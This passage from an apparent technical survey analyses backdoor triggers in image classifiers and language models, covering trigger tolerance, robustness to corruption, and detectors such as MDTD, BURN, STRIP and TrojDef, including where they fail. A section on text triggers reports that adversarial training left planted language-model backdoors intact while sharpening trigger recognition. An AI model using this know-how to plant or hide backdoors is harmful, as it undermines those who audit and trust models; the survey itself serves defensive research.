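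Even triggers with the higher scores in the table tolerated large changes. If the patch on TinyImageNet was also 6 by 6 pixels, its score of 34% means the trigger still tolerated about 93% of the largest possible change. Two backdoors that Qiu and colleagues deliberately made narrow on CIFAR-10 scored 87% and 85%, but still survived changes of length 6.4 and 6.7, not far below 7.76.

A trigger that survives the least damaging change may still fail after others, as IAD's triggers do. IAD's exclusivity on CIFAR-10 is only 6%, so its triggers can survive very large changes, but Nguyen and Tran found that a pattern made for one image usually fails on another. The results differ because Qiu and colleagues' search picks whichever change does the least damage, while IAD trains the model to reject patterns made for other images.

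Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for ISSBA's higher scores. ISSBA changes each pixel by at most about 0.05, which leaves little room to vary the trigger, and it gives each image its own trigger. The higher scores on TinyImageNet are harder to explain. TinyImageNet has 200 classes where CIFAR-10 has ten, its images are twice as wide and high, and they used a different network for it. Any of these differences could matter. For a trigger that covers the whole image, the larger size also raises the exponent in the formula.

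A clean model would be a useful control here too. The search adjusts the change to keep the target label, so it may find an ordinary adversarial pattern that would produce this label without any backdoor. This is unlikely in the patch results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, where the change had to be almost exactly the largest possible. It is more likely where the harmless change is shorter, and the score could then make a backdoor look more tolerant than it is.

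### One-pixel triggers

A tiny trigger can still be reliable. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which presents an open-source platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, reports that a single pixel is often enough for an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%. This extends the result of Gu and colleagues, whose single bright pixel worked almost perfectly on handwritten digits.

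The size of a one-pixel trigger limits its tolerance. A colour pixel has three values between 0 and 1, so no change to it can have an L2 length above 1.73. Even if a model accepted the pixel at any strength above a quarter, the tolerance would still be lower than for many larger patches. Dividing the tolerance by the length of the largest possible change makes the comparison fairer.

Position also matters more for a small trigger. A 6 by 6 patch shifted sideways by one pixel still covers 30 of its original 36 positions, but a single-pixel trigger shifted by the same amount no longer covers its original position. Whether the shifted pixel still works depends on whether the network learned to respond to a bright pixel in one place or anywhere.

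### Does a trigger fail suddenly or gradually?

On a single image, a trigger fails suddenly, because the label changes when the image crosses the decision boundary. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over many images, each with its own tolerance, meaning how much the trigger can be disturbed before it fails. As the disturbance grows, the ASR falls by the share of images whose tolerance has just been exceeded. The more similar the images' tolerances are, the more steeply the ASR falls.

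Zhu and colleagues measured how well a *BadNets* trigger survives changes to the image, using a backdoored ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. They added the trigger to the test images and then altered each whole image with a standard set of corruptions, with five severity levels each. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at each level.

| Corruption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
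| Higher brightness | 91.2% | 88.7% | 85.6% | 81.0% | 74.6% |
| Lower contrast | 70.0% | 55.2% | 16.8% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| JPEG compression | 71.4% | 61.2% | 59.2% | 44.3% | 39.2% |

Under brightening, the ASR falls by at most 6.4 percentage points from one level to the next, but under lower contrast it falls by 38.4 points between levels 2 and 3 alone. The levels are not equal steps in any norm, so part of this difference may come from how the makers of the test set chose them. The ordering still makes sense, because brightening shifts the patch and its surroundings together and so keeps most of the difference between them, whereas lowering the contrast shrinks it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which includes much of a small patch with sharp edges.

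These results fit well with the exclusivity scores. A patch can still work after a change that exaggerates its contrasts and fail after one that weakens them, though the two experiments used different networks and possibly different patches.

One can't tell from the ASR alone whether a corruption has disabled the backdoor or made the whole image unreadable, because at the highest severities a clean image may get a wrong label too. One also needs the clean accuracy under the same corruption. Qiu and colleagues measured both on one of their deliberately narrow backdoors. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 lowered clean accuracy from 94.85% to 69.79%, much more than it lowered the ASR, which fell from 99.98% to 90.54%.

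This is less surprising if we look at the patch alone. Noise of that strength has a length of about 2.8 over a whole CIFAR-10 image but only about 0.5 over the 108 values of the patch, and most of it points in directions that do no damage. Zhu and colleagues note that a defender could disable a backdoor by adding noise if the trigger tolerated less noise than the ordinary task. With this backdoor, the noise would ruin the ordinary predictions first.

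### Moved, resized and photographed patches

A trigger on a real object changes in several ways at once. Pang and colleagues describe a trigger by a mask that sets its shape and position, a transparency that sets how strongly it mixes with the image, and a pattern that sets its colours. The searches for tolerance and exclusivity change only the values inside a fixed mask, so a backdoor could score as highly tolerant on both and still fail if the trigger moved by a few pixels.

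How well a patch trigger works after it is moved depends a good deal on the training data. In one attack by Chen and colleagues, the trigger appears at a random position in each poisoned image. According to Pang and colleagues, this makes the trojaned model respond to the trigger wherever it appears. A defender who finds the pattern anywhere in the image has therefore found a working trigger.

Photographs of a patch also vary in size, angle, lighting and focus. Gu and colleagues trained a backdoor on digitally altered images, and it still worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note. One photograph isn't enough to tell how often this would happen. The corruption results suggest that it would depend on the conditions. Bright daylight might do little harm, but fog or heavy video compression could lower the contrast or remove enough detail to break the trigger.

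### Why ordinary training produces tolerant triggers

A network's training does not stop when the trigger starts to work. In the toy model, a triggered input gets the target label once $a$ is above 2, but the usual loss function, here $\ln(1+e^{-(a-2)})$, keeps falling as $a$ grows:

| Weight a | Loss on the triggered input | Activation threshold | Trigger tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
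| 3 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Increasing $a$ makes the model more confident on triggered inputs and widens the range of weakened triggers that work. It has no effect on clean inputs, because $x_2$ is 0 there. In a real network, clean images do have content in the trigger's area, so training somewhat discourages a rule that is too broad. But this effect is weak, because clean images rarely contain anything like a block of random pixels in a corner.

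The trigger is also easy to learn. Qiu and colleagues point out that networks pick up such strong, simple features more readily than the complex features that distinguish real objects. In their *BadNets* experiments, they poisoned 1% of the training data, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. These images show different objects on different backgrounds and share only the patch and the target label. Training therefore teaches the network to give the target label when it sees the patch, whatever else is in the picture, which explains why the backdoor survives changes outside the patch.

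Tolerance to changes in the patch itself has another cause, which is that many rules fit the poisoned images equally well. The network could respond to the exact pattern, to any high-contrast block in the same place, or to a few of the patch's pixels. Nothing in ordinary poisoned data favours the rule that requires the exact pattern, and a broader one may be simpler to learn.

Data augmentation can further widen the range of triggers that work. People who train image classifiers commonly shift, crop, mirror or recolour the training images at random so that the model learns to ignore such changes. If the trigger is already in an image when this happens, the model is also trained on shifted, mirrored and recoloured triggers with the target label, and each of these versions then works as a trigger too.

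Every trigger also tolerates some change. Zhu and colleagues explain that a neural network is a continuous function, so a trigger still works after a small enough change. Suppose the target label leads by a margin $m$ on a triggered input, and near that input the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The tolerance is then at least $m/L$. For example, if $m$ is 3 and $L$ is 5, no change smaller than 0.6 can break the trigger. A trigger that tolerates only tiny changes must therefore have either a small margin or a margin that changes steeply near the triggered input.

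### Triggers made of text

In a language model, the trigger is usually a word, a phrase or some other feature of the prompt. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody can fade a token to 40% of its strength, so changes come in whole steps, such as deleting, replacing, respelling or moving a token.

For a text trigger, the activation threshold is the number of trigger tokens that must appear in the prompt, and it may depend on which tokens they are. A trigger of three words has three versions with one word missing and three with only one word left. A tester can measure the attack success rate for each of these six partial triggers, for the five other orders of the three words, and for the full phrase at the beginning, middle and end of a prompt. Trigger tolerance is the smallest number of edits that stops the trigger from working. This measure is crude, since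 replacing a word with a synonym and replacing it with an unrelated word both count as one edit. A single typing error can also split one token into several, so a change that a reader barely notices may greatly alter the model's input.

The reasoning about images suggests that a text trigger should still work with words missing if it keeps one word so rare that it appears only in the poisoned examples, because the model can rely on that word alone. If all the trigger's words are common, ordinary training examples contain each of them without the hidden behaviour, so the model is more likely to respond only to the combination.

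Later training can also change how exact a trigger is. The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* studied language models with deliberately planted backdoors. Its adversarial training used prompts that produced the hidden behaviour without the real trigger, and taught the models to respond harmlessly to them. The models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, and the backdoor remained. Such training can remove the near-misses that might have alerted a tester, while the exact trigger still works.

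## Are triggered inputs farther from the boundary, and can that expose them?

If a trigger still works after large changes to it, we would expect a triggered input to need a larger perturbation than a clean one before its label changes. A defender could measure the perturbation each input needs and flag those that need an unusually large one. This test may be unreliable, because in the linear example the triggered input was farther from the boundary than the clean one only when the model relied heavily on the trigger.

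### How far out triggered inputs lie

In *BURN*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the L2 boundary distance of 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images on each of three datasets, using a search similar to DeepFool. They used seven attacks and poisoned 10% of the training data. In the table, "input-aware" is Nguyen and Tran's attack, and SSBA is the attack Qiu and colleagues call ISSBA. LF uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern, and TrojanNN uses a pattern optimised to excite particular neurons.

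| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| BadNets patch | 1.12 | 0.80 | 2.42 |
| Blended overlay | 1.23 | 0.91 | 3.39 |
| Input-aware | 1.05 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| LF | 1.31 | 0.69 | 3.13 |
| SSBA | 0.86 | 0.63 | 3.92 |
| Clean-label | 2.15 | 3.69 | 4.81 |
| TrojanNN | 2.81 | 2.65 | 4.59 |

The poisoned images were farther from the boundary in all 21 comparisons, by factors of 1.5 (SSBA on CIFAR-10) to 14 (the clean-label attack on CIFAR-100). The clean-label figures probably overstate how well the method works. In a training image of a frog with a trigger for "frog", both the content and the trigger support the label, but in a triggered image of a cat at test time, only the trigger does.

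Averages also don't show how much the two groups overlap. On CIFAR-100, the poisoned image was farther from the boundary than the clean one in 80% of random pairs for SSBA, 91% to 94% for the patch, overlay, input-aware and LF attacks, and more than 99% for the other two.

Rajabi and colleagues made the comparison with random noise, using 200 clean and 200 triggered inputs for each of six triggers on five image datasets. The average noise radius was larger for triggered inputs in 29 of the 30 cases. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.015 for clean inputs and between 0.31 and 0.89 for triggered ones. The exception was L2 inv, a nearly invisible trigger, on the GTSRB traffic sign dataset, where triggered inputs averaged 0.24 and clean ones 0.31.

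*Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) tested the opposite hypothesis, that triggered inputs stay close to their original class. If so, noise around them should produce an unusually mixed set of labels. The paper instead found less mixing around inputs with a working trigger than around clean ones, and the more reliably the trigger worked, the less mixing there was. But some adversarial perturbations also reduced mixing, as did patterns that defences had reconstructed while searching for a trigger. An input can therefore lie unusually far from the boundary without carrying the attacker's trigger.

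### MDTD: an alarm based on distance

Rajabi and colleagues' detector, MDTD, is meant for someone who has a finished model and some clean inputs but knows neither the trigger nor the target label. It has two stages:

1. Estimate the smallest change that alters the label of the incoming input, with FGSM, its iterated version (IFGSM) or HopSkipJump.
2. Estimate the same distance for a set of clean inputs, 500 in the image tests, and fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to the results. Choose a false-alarm rate $\gamma$ and flag the incoming input if its distance $d$ satisfies

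$$|d-\mu| > \alpha\sigma, \qquad \alpha = \Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma/2)$$

For a false-alarm rate of 15%, $\alpha$ is 1.44. If the clean distances average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the rule flags anything above 0.644 or below 0.356. The lower cutoff is odd because the method relies on triggered inputs being farther from the boundary. A rule that flagged only large distances could use a cutoff of 0.604 at the same false-alarm rate and would catch more triggered inputs.

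A Gaussian is also a doubtful fit, because distances cannot be negative. The clean noise radii on CIFAR-10 average 0.015 with a standard deviation of 0.046, so a Gaussian would put more than a third of them below zero. The distances from FGSM may fit better, but the chosen false-alarm rate doesn't always hold. In the audio tests, Rajabi and colleagues aimed for 15% and got between 20% and 22%.

The paper gives a separate formula for users with 30 or fewer clean inputs, in which the cutoff shrinks as the number of clean inputs grows. That suits an estimate of the average distance, but individual inputs vary around the average no matter how precisely the average is known, so the formula may not produce the false-alarm rate the user asked for. The image tests had more than 30 clean inputs, so they didn't use this formula.

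The table gives the lowest and highest rates over the six triggers. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Flower102 contains 102 kinds of flower.

| Dataset | IFGSM, detected | IFGSM, false alarms | HopSkipJump, detected | HopSkipJump, false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 93–100% | 3–6% | 71–100% | 3–7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71–100% | 13–17% | 81–100% | 14–17% |
| GTSRB | 66–100% | 9–19% | 7–100% | 2–39% |
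| SVHN | 89–100% | 10–17% | 81–100% | 16–30% |
| Flower102 | 4–100% | 13–15% | 1–100% | 12–18% |

With IFGSM, MDTD caught at least 95% of the triggered inputs in 19 of the 30 cases. False alarms are the larger practical problem. If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger and the false-alarm rate is 15%, the user gets about 150 false alarms for every triggered input.

HopSkipJump did nearly as well as IFGSM on most triggers, which is encouraging for users who cannot see inside the model. But it failed on L2 inv, catching 6.7% of those inputs on GTSRB and 1.3% on Flower102, compared with 66% and 59% for IFGSM. If the search overestimates the distances of clean inputs, they appear as far from the boundary as triggered ones, even if the true distances differ.

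Besides images, Rajabi and colleagues tested MDTD on four sets of graphs, which represent molecules, the internal structure of Windows programs and networks of scientific co-authors. For graphs, the search changes the numbers attached to the nodes. With IFGSM, MDTD caught between 96% and 100% of triggered graphs, with false alarm rates between 0% and 13%. On one set of molecules, plain FGSM caught only 25% of triggered graphs while IFGSM caught all of them, so a better search can matter a great deal. For short recordings of ten spoken commands, the reported scores work out to a detection rate of about 82%.

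The MDTD paper leaves text as an open problem, and suggests counting how many words one must remove before the output changes sharply. It also reports that an attacker who knows about MDTD can weaken it, though this usually lowers the model's accuracy or makes the attack less effective.

### BURN: cleaning a model with the same distances

Su and colleagues also found that pushing poisoned CIFAR-10 images out of the target label restored the true label for between 90% and 96% of the images in each class, while clean images scattered evenly over the other labels. In one example, a ship that the network had misclassified as an "airplane" because of the trigger was classified as a "ship" again. The similarity between the network's internal features for this image and for the clean original also rose from 0.52 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the features point in the same direction.

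This makes sense if the trigger overrides the content without removing it. The network still detects features of a ship, so "ship" is likely to have the second-highest score, and weakening the trigger a little makes that score the highest again.

BURN uses both findings to clean a model that someone has trained on data from an untrusted source. It needs no separate set of clean images:

1. Measure the boundary distance of every training image and select the 0.5% that lie farthest out.
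2. Give each selected image the label it received on crossing the boundary, and fine-tune the model on these images. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target label.
3. Compare the outputs of the fine-tuned model with those of a frozen copy of the original. The outputs should differ most on poisoned images.
4. Score every training image by its distance and by this difference. Relabel the highest-scoring images, keep the labels of the lowest-scoring ones, and fine-tune on both groups.
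5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 20 rounds.

The score is

$$S = (1-\omega)\,\text{BD} + \omega\,\text{PD}$$

where BD is the boundary distance divided by the largest distance in the dataset, PD is the difference between the two models' outputs, and $\omega$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6 over the rounds. Consider a clean image that happens to lie far out, with BD = 0.8 and PD = 0.1, and a poisoned image with BD = 0.5 and PD = 0.9. At first their scores are close, 0.59 and 0.62. By the end they are 0.38 and 0.74. The second measurement thus corrects some of the mistakes that distance alone would make.

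On CIFAR-100 with a BadNets patch, BURN lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from about 91% to 2.5%, while accuracy fell from about 65.4% to 64.4%. Su and colleagues also tested how many correctly relabelled images a single round of fine-tuning needs. With 30 images, the ASR fell to 3.2% for the overlay but only to 12.3% for the patch. With 50 images, it fell to 2.3% for the overlay and 5.1% for the patch, but accuracy fell by four to five percentage points. BURN can therefore work without finding most of the poisoned images, as long as the ones it selects are poisoned.

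That condition is easy to meet when 10% of the data is poisoned. But 0.5% of 50,000 training images is 250, so if the attacker poisoned only 50, at least 200 of the selected images would be clean ones that now have a wrong label. Su and colleagues assume that an attack needs a certain share of poisoned data to work, but Chen and colleagues needed only 50 images, less than 0.01% of their training set. Su and colleagues acknowledge that BURN depends on detecting poisoned samples accurately and plan to combine it with better detectors.

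Clean-label attacks raise another difficulty. A poisoned image of a frog is already correctly labelled "frog", so any new label it gets by crossing the boundary must be wrong. Training on that wrong label can still break the link between the trigger and the target label, but it also teaches the model to misclassify frogs.

### Filters that skip the search for the boundary

A search for the nearest boundary is slow, so several filters simply disturb the input and look at how the model reacts. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend each incoming image with up to 100 clean ones and measure how undecided the model is about the blends. The measure is entropy, averaged over the $N$ blends:

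$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives label $i$ on blend $n$. The entropy is 0 if one label gets all the probability, 1 if two labels split it evenly, and 3.3 if ten do. When a cat image is blended with a truck image, the probability tends to be spread over several labels. If the cat image carries a trigger, the model should give the target label a high probability on every blend. The user fits a normal distribution to the entropies of clean inputs and flags any input whose entropy is below, say, the 1st percentile of that distribution.

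Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with a small square and no triggered inputs in the other four tests, which covered digits, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. For one small trigger on CIFAR-10, the lowest entropy of a clean input was 0.029 and the highest entropy of a triggered input was below 0.00000001.

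STRIP's entropy measures the model's confidence in its label for each blend, not agreement between blends. If a model confidently gave ten different labels to ten blends, the entropy would be close to zero and STRIP would flag the input. When Rajabi and colleagues tested STRIP for comparison, they instead flagged an input if at least 10 of 20 blends kept the same label. On CIFAR-10, this version caught 93% to 99.9% of triggered inputs but also flagged 26% to 30% of clean ones. Their networks and triggers also differed from those in the original STRIP tests, so the gap between the two sets of results has several possible causes.

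STRIP tests the activation threshold more than boundary distance. If both images have equal weight in the blend, the trigger is at half strength, mixed with whatever the other image has in the same place. The trigger should still work if its activation threshold is 40% of full strength, but not if it is 70%.

Liu, Khreishah and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TROJDEF)*, report that STRIP's performance drops sharply with some other networks and training settings. Their filter, TrojDef, adds random noise to the input, whereas STRIP adds other images. Let $p_1$ be the share of noisy copies that get the most common label and $p_2$ the share that get the runner-up. They prove that $p_1 - p_2$ equals 1 for every triggered input and is smaller for every clean one, provided that the backdoor works perfectly, the user tests infinitely many copies, and the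 noise has the same distribution as the training data, shifted by subtracting the original image.

That last condition changes what the theorem is about, because subtracting the original image removes its content and the "noise" then puts random content in its place. The proof therefore shows that a perfect trigger works on any background, which is nearly the definition of a perfect trigger. It doesn't show how much noise the trigger itself can withstand. Liu and colleagues accept that the conditions are hard to meet, and use ordinary Gaussian noise in practice.

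In TrojDef's experiments, noise over the whole image disturbed the trigger so much that detection was poor for some combinations of dataset, network and trigger. TrojDef therefore adds noise only to the blue channel, in a square of random size and position, and uses weaker noise on bright images. Noise on the red or green channel worked much worse. With these adjustments, TrojDef missed fewer than 0.5% of triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1% in nearly all experiments. Because detection depends so much on where the noise goes, the results suggest that triggered inputs are not robust to noise in general.

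TrojDef's score is based on $\sigma(p_1-p_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise strength. The certified radius uses the same three numbers in a different formula, so the score can be seen as a rough estimate of that radius, restricted to one colour and part of the image.

*RPP* (2026), a detector of poisoned training images, assumes that noise lowers the probability of the target label on a triggered input. Under that assumption, it guarantees detection if the trigger's L2 length exceeds a certain bound. *RPP* and TrojDef can both be right, because noise might lower the probability from 99.9% to 95% without changing the label.

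Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, also filter training data. Their method, MeCa, overwrites a randomly placed patch of each image with adversarial noise, a pattern computed from the gradient to do as much damage as possible, and measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, the predictions for most poisoned images barely moved. However, Pu and colleagues found that some clean images were just as stable, so they don't try to pick out the poisoned images directly. MeCa proceeds as follows:

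1. Select a small number of images whose predictions move most, which are almost certainly clean.
2. Train the model to get these images wrong, and train it further on the rest.
3. Repeat this until the model has forgotten most of its ordinary task but still responds to the trigger.
4. Treat every image that this model mislabels as clean, and train a new model on those images.

Across five attacks on each of four datasets, the average ASR of the new models was between 0% and 0.53%. Their accuracy was within about two percentage points of the undefended models' accuracy on three datasets. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, it was 70%, compared with 94% for the undefended models.

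The theory behind MeCa is weaker than these results. Pu and colleagues model the network as a simple kernel method, which labels an input by its similarity to the training images. They argue that a poisoned image keeps the target label under a perturbation when the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, but they poisoned only 5% of the data in their experiments. Their theorem also sets no limit on the perturbation, so it would cover one that removes the trigger and restores the clean image, which a working model would give its correct label instead of the target label.

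The five methods therefore measure different things:

| Method | What it checks | What it does to the input | Nearest threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDTD | Incoming inputs | Searches for the smallest label-changing perturbation | Boundary distance |
| BURN | Training data | Same, measured in L2 | Boundary distance |
| STRIP | Incoming inputs | Blends in other images | Activation threshold, near half strength |
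| TrojDef | Incoming inputs | Adds noise to part of the blue channel | Certified radius, in a few directions |
| MeCa | Training data | Overwrites a random patch | Trigger tolerance if the patch hits the trigger |

The disturbance in MeCa usually misses a small trigger, and the one in TrojDef often does too. When that happens, the filter tests only whether the label depends on the rest of the image. TrojDef may therefore flag an input as triggered when MDTD classifies it as clean, because MDTD's search can also alter the trigger.

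### Weak triggers and unusual label mappings

In the linear example, a trigger can work and still leave its inputs close to the boundary, and Rajabi and colleagues' results fit this. In 22 of their 30 cases the ASR was above 98%, and MDTD with IFGSM detected 98% of triggered inputs on average. In the other eight cases, where the ASR was between 90% and 97%, it detected 69% on average. Failed triggers can explain only a little of this gap, because at most about one triggered input in ten failed to get the target label.

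The worst case was the white BadNets square on Flower102. The trigger worked on 90% of inputs, but MDTD flagged only 4% of triggered inputs, compared with 13% of clean ones. The triggered inputs must have been at ordinary distances from the boundary. Rajabi and colleagues point out that the dataset contains white flowers, which makes a white square hard to distinguish from clean content, but the model could evidently tell them apart most of the time. A more specific explanation would be that the model learned from clean white flowers not to react too strongly to white areas, so the square could change the label without pushing the image far past the boundary. Neither explanation covers L2 inv, which also did badly on this dataset but is not a white square.

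A faint trigger need not be weak in this sense, because a model trained on it can learn to give it a lot of weight. Gao and colleagues trained backdoors with a small trigger at 10% to 50% opacity, and STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered inputs with the false-alarm rate set at 0.5%. The margin was much narrower for a Hello Kitty overlay at 30% opacity, where the highest entropy of a triggered input was 0.0024 and the lowest of a clean input was 0.0035. STRIP still made no errors, but only with a cutoff chosen after seeing both groups.

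STRIP has more difficulty with source-specific triggers, which work only on certain true classes. Gao and colleagues planted one that turned seven CIFAR-10 classes into "horse" 98% of the time but worked on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. The model has learned not to respond to the trigger on ships, so blending a triggered cat with a ship weakens the trigger's effect and raises the entropy. Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective here if the user has only clean inputs, but they say such attacks are outside their threat model. They add that the entropies of clean and triggered inputs still differ visibly, so a user with some triggered examples could probably separate the two. The same difficulty should arise when the target label depends on the true class, for example when the trigger turns each digit into the next one, because blending then changes the target too.

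MeCa's patches don't add content from another class, which may help. Pu and colleagues tested eight attacks, including a source-specific one, and reported an average ASR of almost zero.

Results are mixed for triggers that differ from image to image. SSBA was the hardest attack for BURN to separate on CIFAR-100, but on Tiny ImageNet its images lay eight times as far from the boundary as clean ones, farther than images with a fixed patch. The input-aware attack was about as easy to separate as the fixed patch. Using a different pattern for each image therefore doesn't remove the gap in boundary distance. Such patterns should be a bigger problem for STRIP, since blending changes the image the pattern was made for.

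### Clean inputs that lie far out

Some clean inputs are easy to classify. On GTSRB, the clean noise radii in Rajabi and colleagues' test had a standard deviation of 0.33, larger than their average of 0.31, so many clean signs must have been as stable as triggered ones. Traffic signs are designed to be easy to recognise, and a well-centred stop sign may lie as deep inside its own class as a triggered image does inside the target class. With plain FGSM, MDTD's false-alarm rate reached 39% on GTSRB and 45% on SVHN.

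Clean and poisoned images also overlap in training loss. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that most of the images with the lowest loss after training are poisoned, but some clean images have a loss just as low. Like MeCa, it responds by strengthening the backdoor until the two groups separate more clearly. This requires control over training, so it doesn't help someone who has to decide about a single incoming image.

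A fixed cutoff treats an easy clean image and a triggered one alike if they lie equally far from the boundary. Comparing each image with what is expected of a clean image of the same kind can avoid this. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does so for training data, using the network's internal features instead of distances. It reconstructs each image's features from a small set of clean reference images and looks for consistent deviations in what remains. Averaged over twelve attacks, the method detected more than 99.5% of poisoned images on each of three datasets and flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. An equivalent method for distances would compare an incoming stop sign's distance with those of clean stop signs rather than those of all clean inputs. This would require enough clean images of every class to estimate the spread of distances for each.

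## How does a backdoor change the boundary around clean inputs?

MDTD, STRIP and BURN compare triggered inputs with clean ones, so they work only if triggered inputs arrive or are already in the training data. Someone who has just downloaded a model may have only a few dozen clean images. They can scan the model before using it only if the backdoor changes the decision boundary around those images and they know what that boundary looks like in a model without a backdoor.

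### Boundaries in untampered networks

Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training perturbs the training images to fool the network, then trains it to give the correct label anyway. On CIFAR-10, a change of L2 length 0.1 in the worst direction lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 51%, and a change of 0.25 lowered it to 2%. The adversarially trained network was less accurate on unperturbed images, at 91%, but still had 65% accuracy at a length of 0.5 and 36% at a length of 1. Its boundary was therefore roughly five to ten times as far from a typical image.

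Paiton and colleagues searched for the decision boundary along perpendicular directions. Even in the direction with the tenth-nearest crossing, a change of 0.25 altered the ordinary network's label for about nine images in ten. Random mixtures of these directions usually reached the boundary at similar distances, so the nearby crossings form a large connected region rather than isolated spikes.

Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature, which is how quickly the boundary bends away from a flat surface that touches it. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. It bent more in directions where the boundary was close than in random directions, and adversarial training made it flatter. This curvature affects how far one can trust DeepFool's flat approximation.

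Architecture affected boundary distances much less than training did. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet had almost the same distances. The dataset also had a large effect, with a change of length 2 needed on MNIST to do the same damage as one of length 0.25 on CIFAR-10. A suspicious model's distances are therefore of little use unless compared with those of clean models trained by the same method on similar data.

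### Does a backdoor bring the boundary closer?

Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, argue that a backdoor changes the boundary around clean inputs because the boundary must make room for the poisoned images. They expect this to leave pockets of one class's region close to another class, so that a smaller perturbation would move an input from one to the other. They also expect the network to respond more strongly to small local patterns, because the trigger is such a pattern.

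To test a model, they search for a universal perturbation. The search uses DeepFool's steps on batches of clean images and combines them into one perturbation of limited size. It stops when the perturbation changes the label of 80% of the images, or after a set number of rounds. They call the perturbation's L1 length its energy $E$ and define the attack difficulty as

$$\gamma = \frac{E}{S}$$

where $S$ is the share of images whose label changes. A perturbation with an energy of 200 that works on 80% of images has a difficulty of 250. If it worked on only half of them, the difficulty would be 400. On the hypothesis, trojaned models should have lower values than clean ones.

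Cassandra computes one perturbation limited in L-infinity and another limited in L2, then passes both perturbations and their difficulties to a neural network instead of simply comparing $\gamma$ with a cutoff. Part of the network processes the whole perturbation as an image, and another part processes the 50 by 50 pixel window where the perturbation is strongest, which may resemble the trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on models known to be clean or trojaned. Its accuracy was 94.4% on small MNIST networks, 92.5% on the 200 models of TrojAI's Round 0 and 92.0% on the 1,000 models of Round 1. Neural Cleanse scored between 67.5% and 76.6% on the same three sets.

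These results are good, but they are weak evidence that the boundary is closer to clean inputs. The paper presents that claim as a hypothesis and illustrates it with a drawing, but has no table comparing the energies of clean and trojaned models. In its ablation on Round 0, the detector reached 85% accuracy from the pictures of the perturbations alone, and adding the energy $\gamma$ raised this to 92.5%, or about 15 more models out of 200. Most of the information was therefore in the perturbation's pattern.

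The evidence is stronger for the distance to the target label. Zhang and colleagues also computed $\gamma$ separately for each label, using changes aimed at that label, and looked for an outlier. Among models already known to be trojaned, the outlier was the correct target label in 92% to 99% of cases. The backdoor apparently made that label easier to reach, which need not change the distance to the nearest boundary.

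Edraki and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on Cassandra, measured that distance directly. They built 3,460 models, about half of them clean, and ran DeepFool on all the validation images for each model. The backdoored models use several label mappings. In a many-to-one mapping, the trigger sends every class to the same target label. In a many-to-many mapping, each class has its own target, so a triggered cat might become a dog and a triggered dog a frog. A mixed mapping combines the two. The table gives the average boundary distance. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

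| Models | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrojAI Round 0 | 5.73 | 3.44 | not tested | not tested |
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |

With a many-to-one backdoor, the boundary was closer to clean inputs than in clean models on all four sets, by 40% on Round 0 but only 3% on CIFAR-10. With a many-to-many backdoor, it was about 6% farther away on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so a scanner that flagged short distances would rate these trojaned models as safer than clean ones.

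Edraki and colleagues suggest that poisoned images in a many-to-many attack act as a regulariser, discouraging the network from learning an overly complicated boundary. Each target label receives poisoned images from only one class, and the network can't treat the trigger as evidence for any single label because the right label also depends on the object. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it separately. They also mention adding background noise to input images to keep the backdoor from being triggered by accident, and training with noise can push a boundary outwards by itself. But if they added noise equally for all mappings, it wouldn't explain why only some of the distances grew.

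Absolute distances are hard to compare between papers. The average for clean CIFAR-10 images is 0.92 here and 0.57 in BURN's measurements, while Paiton and colleagues' results imply a typical distance just above 0.1. One likely reason is that many programs rescale pixel values before passing them to the network, which changes the unit of length. Differences in networks and search methods may account for the rest.

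### Boundary directions that line up

Edraki and colleagues found a more consistent signal in the direction of the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary. These changes usually differ between images in a clean model but are more alike in a trojaned one, as one would expect if many images share a route to another label.

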